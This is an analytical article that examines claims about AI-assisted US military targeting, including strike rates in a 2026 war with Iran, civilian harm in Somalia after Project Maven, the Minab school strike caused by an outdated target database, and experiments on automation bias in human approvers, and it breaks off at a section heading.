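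US forces could already strike far more than 100 targets a day before MSS. In Iraq in 2003, the US and its allies struck 19,898 aimpoints in 30 days, or about 663 a day. An aimpoint is the exact spot a weapon should hit. A large target such as a factory may have several, but the rate would fall to 100 targets a day only if the average target had almost seven. The campaign's opening was heavier than average, with coalition aircraft flying nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March alone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003).

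Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a much smaller claim when he used that war as his comparison. Israel National News quotes him as saying the first 24 hours in Iran were "nearly double the scale". The "tenfold" figure might be right for something narrower, such as the number of new targets analysts could develop from imagery in a day.

Several things besides AI contributed to the first day's total. Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury* lists more than 100 aircraft, including B-2 bombers from the United States, Tomahawk missiles, and cyber operations that disrupted Iranian communications. Israel may also have struck some of the targets. CSIS credits the 1,000 targets to the US, but Sandboxx, a military news site, credits them to US and Israeli forces together.

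The military also had time to prepare. Cooper described the deployment of over 50,000 troops and 200 fighters as the largest US buildup in the Middle East in a generation. The president's final order reached the Pentagon at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February, according to California Insider's *How Operation Epic Fury Unfolded*, and the operation began at 1:15 the next morning. The staff had almost certainly prepared most of the target list before the order came. MSS may have made a real contribution to that work over several weeks, but the first day's total would then be a poor measure of how fast it finds targets.

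Manson, who established that US forces were using MSS in the war, told Hendrix that the thousand targets don't "have to be because of AI".

### Another fivefold gain from language models

CSIS also cites an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who claims that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to the tenfold gain from computer vision. Other accounts describe the fivefold gain as an increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. Hvylya writes that these were targets US forces hit, while GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, describes them as targets the system could process.

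Hvylya's version can't describe the war with Iran, because at 5,000 strikes a day US forces would have hit 190,000 targets in 38 days, and the White House counted just over 13,000. GZERO's version is more plausible, but it gives the system's capacity, of which the military used only a fraction. If US forces hit 1,000 of the 13,000 targets on the first day, they averaged about 324 a day over the other 37.

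The software presumably did not get slower after the first day, so something else limited the number of strikes, perhaps munitions, available aircraft, approval time, or a shortage of targets worth hitting. A fivefold gain in processing would do little to ease any of these limits, much as the upgrade in the timing example saved only three minutes.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

According to Harper, Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. "That's using AI at scale," he said. Klare reports a matching White House count from 8 April, which includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

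This is a count of the targets US forces struck while they had MSS. Working out what MSS added would also require knowing how many of those targets AI had found, how many were already on a list, and how many the forces would have struck anyway. The public figures don't separate these groups. They also don't show how many targets the strikes destroyed, or whether a site hit twice counts as two.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives a rough comparison.

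| | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | 38 days |
| Total | 19,898 aimpoints | Over 13,000 targets |
| Average per day | 663 aimpoints | 342 targets |
| Average per day, without support for ground forces | 144 aimpoints | 342 targets |

The last row is a fairer comparison than the third, in which the 2003 war seems to come out ahead. About 78% of the aimpoints in 2003 supported ground forces (Air Force Magazine, 2003), whereas Iran was an air and missile campaign. In the last row, the daily rate in Iran was about 2.4 times as high as in 2003. The real difference is probably larger, because one target can have several aimpoints. Central Command also began the war with around 200 fighters, compared with more than 700 for the coalition in 2003.

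US forces thus seem to have become much more productive in 23 years, and AI may be one of the reasons. Weapons have also improved since 2003, when almost a third of the bombs and missiles were unguided. Iran's fixed sites had been under study for decades, and Israel was attacking at the same time. The totals aren't enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed.

### Better information and civilian harm

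Advocates also claim that AI makes strikes more precise, usually meaning that fewer bystanders die. Asked about deaths in Somalia, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Manson told The Verge, in an interview that techyes reproduces, that many of the military operators behind Maven also wanted to reduce civilian harm and save American lives.

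The reasoning is plausible. A second sensor might show that the vehicle by the barn is carrying irrigation pipe. A map that marks the farmhouse as inhabited could lead the staff to choose the drone over the rockets, and a more precise position would let them use a smaller warhead. Faster software could also give them more time to watch the farm before deciding.

A force might, however, use the time it saves to attack more targets. Suppose it carries out 100 strikes and harms civilians in 20 of them. Better information then halves the risk to 10%, while faster targeting triples the number of strikes to 300. Each strike is safer, as advocates promised, but 30 strikes now harm civilians, 50% more than before. Advocates could answer that the additional strikes shorten the war or prevent enemy attacks, but that claim needs its own evidence.

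### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, is the closest thing to a public test of the precision claim. It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results, and the last row below is calculated from them by division.

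| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

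The higher rate is also based on few cases, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap as large as that between one in seven and one in five would still arise by chance roughly one time in four.

Airwars collects local reports of harm and grades them. A "fair" rating requires two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed US action, according to The Intercept (2020). The analysis seems to include weaker reports as well. Its minimum for these four years is 104 deaths, but Airwars' archived overview *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, counting only fair or confirmed cases. Airwars may also have revised its records since then. US forces have confirmed only five deaths, so the official count is hardly a usable alternative.

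Some of the strikes may not have been American. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* considers Airwars' data an important source but warns that several forces operate in Somalia, and that using broad criteria can lead to other countries' strikes being attributed to the US. Such errors would distort the comparison if the share of misattributed strikes changed between the two periods.

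Even with perfect records, it would be hard to separate Maven's effects from those of other changes made around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. An earlier article by The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, and it does not mention AI in that connection.

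The rule change alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the military would have carried out the original 64 strikes under either set of rules, harming civilians in nine. The looser rules then allow 89 more strikes, which are riskier, and about 22 of them, or one in four, harm civilians. The total is 31 cases in 153 strikes, just over one in five, even though AI has had no effect. AI could also have prevented some harm, if one in three of the 89 added strikes would have harmed civilians without it. Or it could have increased the harm by supplying false targets. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, so it is consistent with all three explanations.

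Researchers often deal with this problem by looking at a place where the rules changed but the technology did not. Civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the principles, which suggests the rules mattered. But Shabibi notes that Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, so those two countries can't serve as the comparison.

It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. The analysts at Baledogle soon gave up on the first algorithms and returned to them only after the project sent someone to help. Part of the "after" period may therefore have been much like the "before" period.

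Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large sample as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The data support the article's main conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but not the stronger claim readers might take from the headline, that Maven caused the rise in deaths. Palantir replied with its general statement about protecting civilians, and the article contains no response from the Pentagon.

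The link to AI is firmer for the strike during the 2019 raid near Barisha, Syria. Human observers missed the vehicle, and if Maven had missed it too, the commander would probably not have called in the attack. But a rate can't be calculated from one case. During other raids, the same software may have spotted real gunmen, or families whom a commander then avoided, and a list of strikes doesn't include people who weren't attacked. The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026.

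### The data that would settle the matter

The claims about speed and staffing would be fairly easy to test. MSS could record when each target enters and leaves every stage, and the Pentagon could publish typical times for identification, approval and delivery separately. To test the staffing claim, the Pentagon could give the same targets to comparable teams, some using MSS and some not, and count everyone who contributed and the mistakes each team made.

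Measuring AI's effect on civilian harm would require a record of every strike. Each entry would need to include whether AI was involved and at which step, the rules that applied, the type of target, the harm the staff expected and the harm investigators later found. The records should also include strikes that the staff considered but cancelled, because better information may save the most lives in those cases. If the military also introduced new software in stages, to units in random order, researchers could compare units that had it with units that operated under the same rules but were still waiting for it.

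The Pentagon already sends Congress a report on civilian harm that could include some of this information. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the latest report, in which the department acknowledged those deaths in Yemen in 2025.

In other respects, outsiders now have less information. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia so far in 2026. Lawfare notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

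The military itself may not always know what role AI played in a strike. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify the targets, which Airwars calls the first public statement of this kind about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" what role AI had played, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

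## How an error passes through a connected chain

It is hard to establish what AI contributed to a bad strike, partly because an error rarely stays at the step where it began. In a connected chain, the next officer receives the mistake in a record that looks like any other.

Suppose the vehicle by the barn is a truck carrying irrigation pipe, and an analyst wrongly accepts the model's label of "launcher", which had a confidence score of 0.62 based on a single image. If only the type and position move on to the next step, the officer choosing a weapon can't tell how doubtful the label was. Everyone after the analyst then acts sensibly on the information they have: the officer sees that the software suggests a munition suited to launchers, the commander weighs the risk to the farmhouse against the value of destroying a launcher, and the crew receives an order to hit one.

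A false record can do the same damage even when the identification is right. If a clerk enters the farmhouse under the coordinates of the next farm, the software will treat its real location as an empty field when estimating the risk to civilians. A missing update is harder to notice because the record used to be correct. The barn may have been an army storehouse until a farmer bought it in 2015. If nobody has changed the entry, a new system may stamp it with the import date, which makes an old judgement look recent.

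### Five steps and two checks

Suppose a target passes through five steps, each of which is right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Of 1,000 targets, roughly 96 would have at least one error.

The steps could also share their errors. In the extreme case, the same 20 targets are wrong at every step and the other 980 are right. A common source of data can therefore reduce the number of wrong targets, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

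If two officers check those 20 wrong targets independently and each catches 90% of errors, the first catches 18 on average and the second catches 1.8 of the remaining two. That leaves 0.2, or an average of one wrong target in every five such batches. But if all 20 are wrong because their records are out of date, and both officers check each target against its record, the two will match and all 20 may pass with two approvals each.

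Real errors would probably be a mixture, so the table also shows a case in which 15 of the 20 errors come from outdated records and five from typing mistakes, which the checks can catch.

| Source of the 20 errors | Checks | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Two independent checks | 0.2 |
| All from outdated records | Two checks against those records | 20 |
| 15 from outdated records, 5 from typing | Two checks against those records | 15.05 |
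| The same mixture | A third check against those records | 15.005 |
| The same mixture | A third check that uses new images and catches 90% of all errors | About 1.5 |

Another officer checking the same record would catch almost none of the remaining errors, while an officer with a new image would catch nine tenths of them. A military that tested its checks only with typing mistakes would find that each check catches 90% of them, but would learn nothing about the other 15 targets.

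### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

The building was originally part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which was a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there used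 the data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly says that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that target developers did not know.

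The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The commentator dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, offers a plausible guess at how a school could still be listed as part of a base. In this account, the whole compound probably had one entry with several aimpoints, including one on the future school, and that entry then stayed in a contingency plan for war with Iran.

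Old imagery only partly explains the error. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. A picture from 2019 would have shown the fence, which was up by 2016, so either nobody compared the picture with the older classification, or somebody did and missed the difference. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a more recent satellite image, from 1 December 2025, that shows people in front of the school.

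Commanders had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. Commanders approved the targets anyway. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, quotes two sources who attribute this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war and say it contributed directly to the strike.

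Several other safeguards could have caught the error:

- **Newer imagery.** When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with material from NGA. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.
- **Target vetting.** This step tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.
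- **Legal review.** Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have discovered that it was wrong.
- **The no-strike list.** It should have been a separate source, but it was also out of date. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told the Associated Press that this was well known, and that work on the lists stopped when Hegseth cut the office responsible.

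The legal review most clearly resembles the case of two officers checking a target against the same outdated record. The no-strike list failed differently, because it was a second source but nobody had kept it current.

Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 that morning. The school's staff called parents to collect their children, and some children were still waiting when the missiles struck. Just Security reports that the attack involved three missiles and took place between about 10:00 and 10:45. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, and the Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school itself.

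### The death toll and the unpublished report

Iranian authorities controlled access to the site and shut down the internet on the first day of the war. Published death tolls differ considerably.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, final count | Crust News | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars, from open sources | Associated Press | 157 named, including 123 children; estimated range 157 to 168 |
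| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 in total |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, in March | The New York Times | At least 175 |

The two versions of the state media figure conflict, and in one of them the total may have been confused with the number of children. The prosecutor and Airwars give the most detailed counts, and their totals differ by only one.

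According to Cohen, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to a US strike. DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence in the third stage, but nobody had ordered that review by early July. One source called this "damage control", but a US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to supersede the third stage. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. If the target list contained other outdated entries, this restriction made them harder to find.

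An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April. Admiral Cooper said in May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators demanded the full report and an unclassified version by 20 July. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November, according to Crust News. No version appears to have been published as of early December. A UN mission has found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a US war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

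### What is known about AI's part

Klare reports that US forces used MSS across the campaign, and the New York Times reports that Claude worked with it. But no public document shows whether MSS displayed the school as a target, how it ranked the school, or whether a language model ever processed text about it.

The least likely explanation is that an AI model misidentified the school as a base. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who say the base would have been a deliberate target from a list the US had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

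The unpublished report seems to give AI a larger role. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Crust News, it blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Its findings should count for more than the officials' early impressions, because investigators had interviewed the people involved by then. But Bloomberg's account does not identify which AI system people relied on too much, or at which step. Officers may have trusted a list that software had ranked, or assumed that software would flag any outdated entry. Overreliance is something people do, so the finding is compatible with human error.

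Just Security also suggests that if MSS or a similar tool took in the DIA's old codes without verifying them, the software may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A ten-year-old classification could then have looked as well supported as one made that morning. This is a reasonable concern about any such platform, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it happened here.

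### A database failure, or a failure of speed?

Strong evidence indicates that people and an old database produced the original error. The school had separated from the base by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. The analyst's note did not reach the target database because the two systems were not linked, and commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

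A similar error occurred in 1999, long before Maven. The CIA relied on old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the US airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

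On the other reading, all this is true, but speed and integration made the old error more likely to end in a strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to asking only whether AI mistook the school for a target, and argues that AI systems can amplify and institutionalise existing failures.

This could happen even if the software works perfectly. Suppose 2% of old target records are wrong, and the staff can recheck 300 records before a war begins. If the plan contains 300 targets, they can recheck all of them. If better software lets the same force prepare 1,000 targets, 700 go ahead unchecked, and about 14 of those are wrong.

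The reports about Minab fit this pattern fairly well. According to The New Arab, analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, and CNN's sources describe a rush for targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials think the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, while people may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

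But commanders can rush to find targets without AI. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also opened with very heavy strikes, and commanders in any war may decide that they have no time for another review. Investigators would need to know how many entries carried warnings, how much time the staff had, and whether they would have planned fewer strikes without MSS to show that the software made the error more likely. The public evidence for the database failure is much stronger than the evidence that integration contributed, although both explanations could be true.

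### How integration could have stopped it

Better integration might also have prevented the strike. The analyst's 2019 note concerned a known place, so a connected system could have matched its coordinates with the target database, attached the note to the entry for the base, and alerted whoever was responsible. The system would have had to match individual buildings, because the compound as a whole was still a military base.

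If the war plan drew on the database directly instead of holding a copy, a correction would reach the plan as soon as somebody made it, just as an error would. The aimpoint on the school could then disappear from every list that used it, while the rest of the base stayed on those lists.

An expiry rule could have helped even if nobody had found the note. Officers reportedly received warnings that the intelligence was old, but they could still add the targets to the strike list. An expiry rule that blocked old entries would keep them off the list until somebody had checked them again, so the building would stay off even if commanders were in a hurry and did nothing.

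Such a rule takes time to follow, though probably less than one might expect. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets have expired and each takes 20 minutes to recheck, the work takes 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. A staff that has weeks to prepare its first strikes could do this. In an emergency, a named officer could override the block and give a reason. But if most of the database is out of date, overrides may become routine. This is a real risk, since The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

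An entry's expiry date should be counted from the last time somebody established what a building was used for with evidence from outside the entry. Several people reportedly reviewed the building in Minab without correcting its classification. If each review had reset the expiry date, the entry would have looked current throughout.

Software could supply some of that evidence. Albergotti explains that people normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and pass any anomalies to computer vision, which compares old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. A reviewer who suspects nothing has no reason to request one, so it would make more sense to run the comparison on every fixed target first and then have people examine the differences.

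Public information could help too. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. A flag should not delete a target automatically, because an enemy could add a false school to a public map to protect stored missiles.

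The Decoder describes the Pentagon's later announcement of an agentic AI initiative as a move in this direction. Agents that search many systems at once could well find a forgotten note if they have access to the system that contains it. They would also need a way to stop the strike, since the officers at Minab reportedly had a warning and went ahead.

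## What human approval can check

Officers reportedly approved the target in Minab despite warnings that the intelligence was old. Yet the Pentagon usually answers worries about AI in targeting by saying that people make every decision to strike. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven's engineers build tools that "amplify human judgment". Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

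The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what the human has to do. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described this requirement as existing policy in July, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the January AI strategy apparently dropped it. That strategy is a memo, which does not normally repeal a directive.

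Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because people tend to rubber-stamp what the software recommends. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what they can check with the software and time they have.

### What an approver needs

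If the software mislabels a pipe truck as a launcher, the officer who has to approve the strike needs enough time to open the image, ask the analyst a question and hear the answer. She also needs evidence beyond the recommendation. If her screen shows only the label, the confidence score and the suggested weapon, she can check that they are consistent with each other, but not whether the truck is a launcher, because all three come from the same mistake.

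Knowing the system's limits would help her decide what to check. A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives her no more reason to doubt this label than any other, but learning that the model never trained on pipe trucks would give her a reason to examine the load. She also needs a way to act on her doubt, such as keeping the drone overhead for ten more minutes or requesting a second sensor. If she can only approve or reject, and rejecting might let a launcher escape, she will probably approve.

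The approving officer must also be free to refuse. Approving is easier if she has to justify every refusal but no approval, or if her commander counts strikes per shift. Meeting one of these conditions fully does not make up for missing another. Several people had time to review the building in Minab over the years, but the entry they reviewed was wrong.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an approver has all this. An approver who rarely refuses may be rubber-stamping, or the recommendations may be good.

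### One thousand decisions an hour

Time is the easiest of these conditions to test with numbers. The Army's goal for MSS, according to Probasco, is 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. A commander who had to approve every decision alone would have 3.6 seconds for each.

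Since the goal also counts dismissed targets, the last two rows of the table assume that the staff dismiss 900 of the 1,000.

| Who handles the decisions | Time available |
|---|---|
| One approver takes all 1,000 | 3.6 seconds each |
| 20 people share them, one person per decision | 72 seconds each |
| 20 people share them, two people per decision | 36 seconds per person |
| 20 people dismiss 900 in 20 seconds each, then work on the other 100 | 9 minutes of staff time per strike |
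| One approver signs only those 100 | 36 seconds each |

The staff can compare several images in nine minutes. The commander still has only 36 seconds, so she has to rely on the staff to tell her what they were unsure about. If they reported only "launcher, confirmed", she would miss most of what they learned.

The Army may not intend a single cell to reach this rate. Probasco writes of "firing units" in the plural, and ten cells, each with its own approver, would have ten times as long for each decision. The goal is also a few years old. But it includes no minimum time for decisions that end in a strike, and either a careful staff or a reckless one could make 1,000 decisions an hour.

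Just Security asks how much scrutiny US forces could have given the more than 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours in Iran. One officer approving 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Reviewers probably had longer, because the staff had prepared most of the list in advance and several commanders could share the approvals. The Pentagon has not published how long the reviews took.

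### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known reports of very short reviews come from Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used the Gospel system to suggest buildings to attack and Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, that they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. His sources also said the army knew from an earlier sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong.

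If this is accurate, the officers lacked evidence as well as time. Checking that a target is male would reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but even ten minutes spent on that check would not reveal that a man was a rescue worker whose phone use resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

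*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also calls the reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". It cites a later Washington Post investigation and says the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. This comment is only a footnote, though, and both accounts could be true, since an army could accept a high error rate and also review each name quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the group has documented Israel's automated tools in Gaza and assessed the risks to civilians, but the length of a typical review remains in dispute.

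According to Kahn and colleagues, a commander made the most important human decision before any name appeared on a screen, by setting a threshold for how much error to tolerate. An officer who later reviewed a name above that threshold had much less to decide.

### Experiments on trust and distrust

Researchers have measured how people respond to AI advice under controlled conditions. They look for both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

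The strongest evidence of excessive trust comes from research on people outside the military. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

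When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could be wrong. But they could no longer see the marked image and never learned which answers had been right, so they had little except the robot's opinion to go on. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble military procedure.

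Kahn and colleagues gave people a task they could check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with university experience from an earlier nine-country survey, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

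| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Both groups followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants did. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. This result supports giving approvers independent evidence to check advice against.

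Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias, but the numbers don't seem to support that. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with advice in four ninths of them, gives about 524). So the total appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 44.4% therefore can't be read as the share of correct advice that cadets rejected. The measure of automation bias is also incomplete, because it leaves out cadets whose own mistake the AI confirmed.

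Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. They found little evidence that AI knowledge was the reason, because neither participants' background in AI nor their trust in it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. This finding is also a reason for caution about attitude surveys, because what officers say about AI may not predict how they act on its advice. One such survey is Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), which asked officers at two US war colleges what shapes their trust in AI.

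The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so an undeserved reputation for thorough testing made bad advice more persuasive.

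The most realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, or distrust of the system, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. One of the researchers writes in a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

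This is a serious challenge to Khlaaf's claim, since the participants were military personnel and the system closely resembled a real one. But officers could take longer to approve a machine's recommendation and still miss a bad one. If they trust human intelligence more, they may also be less likely to question it, and the mistake at Minab began with a human classification. Experiments also lack the pressure of a commander waiting for the next target.

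Explanations of the AI's reasoning reduced the Israeli participants' aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A higher approval rate is an improvement only if most of the extra approvals are for sound recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, found that a robot's advice could change moral choices, and that many cadets changed back when the robot later recommended protecting civilians. Research for the Australian Army Research Centre on AI that interprets images concluded that some ethical worries about it are premature, and that some hopes that it will improve ethical decisions may be unfounded.

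Better software could make an approver less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and a wary officer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. An improved version gets only 20 wrong, but the officer has relaxed and catches six, leaving 14. The software makes 80% fewer mistakes, but the number that reach the crew falls by only 30%.

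### Davidovic's argument about agents

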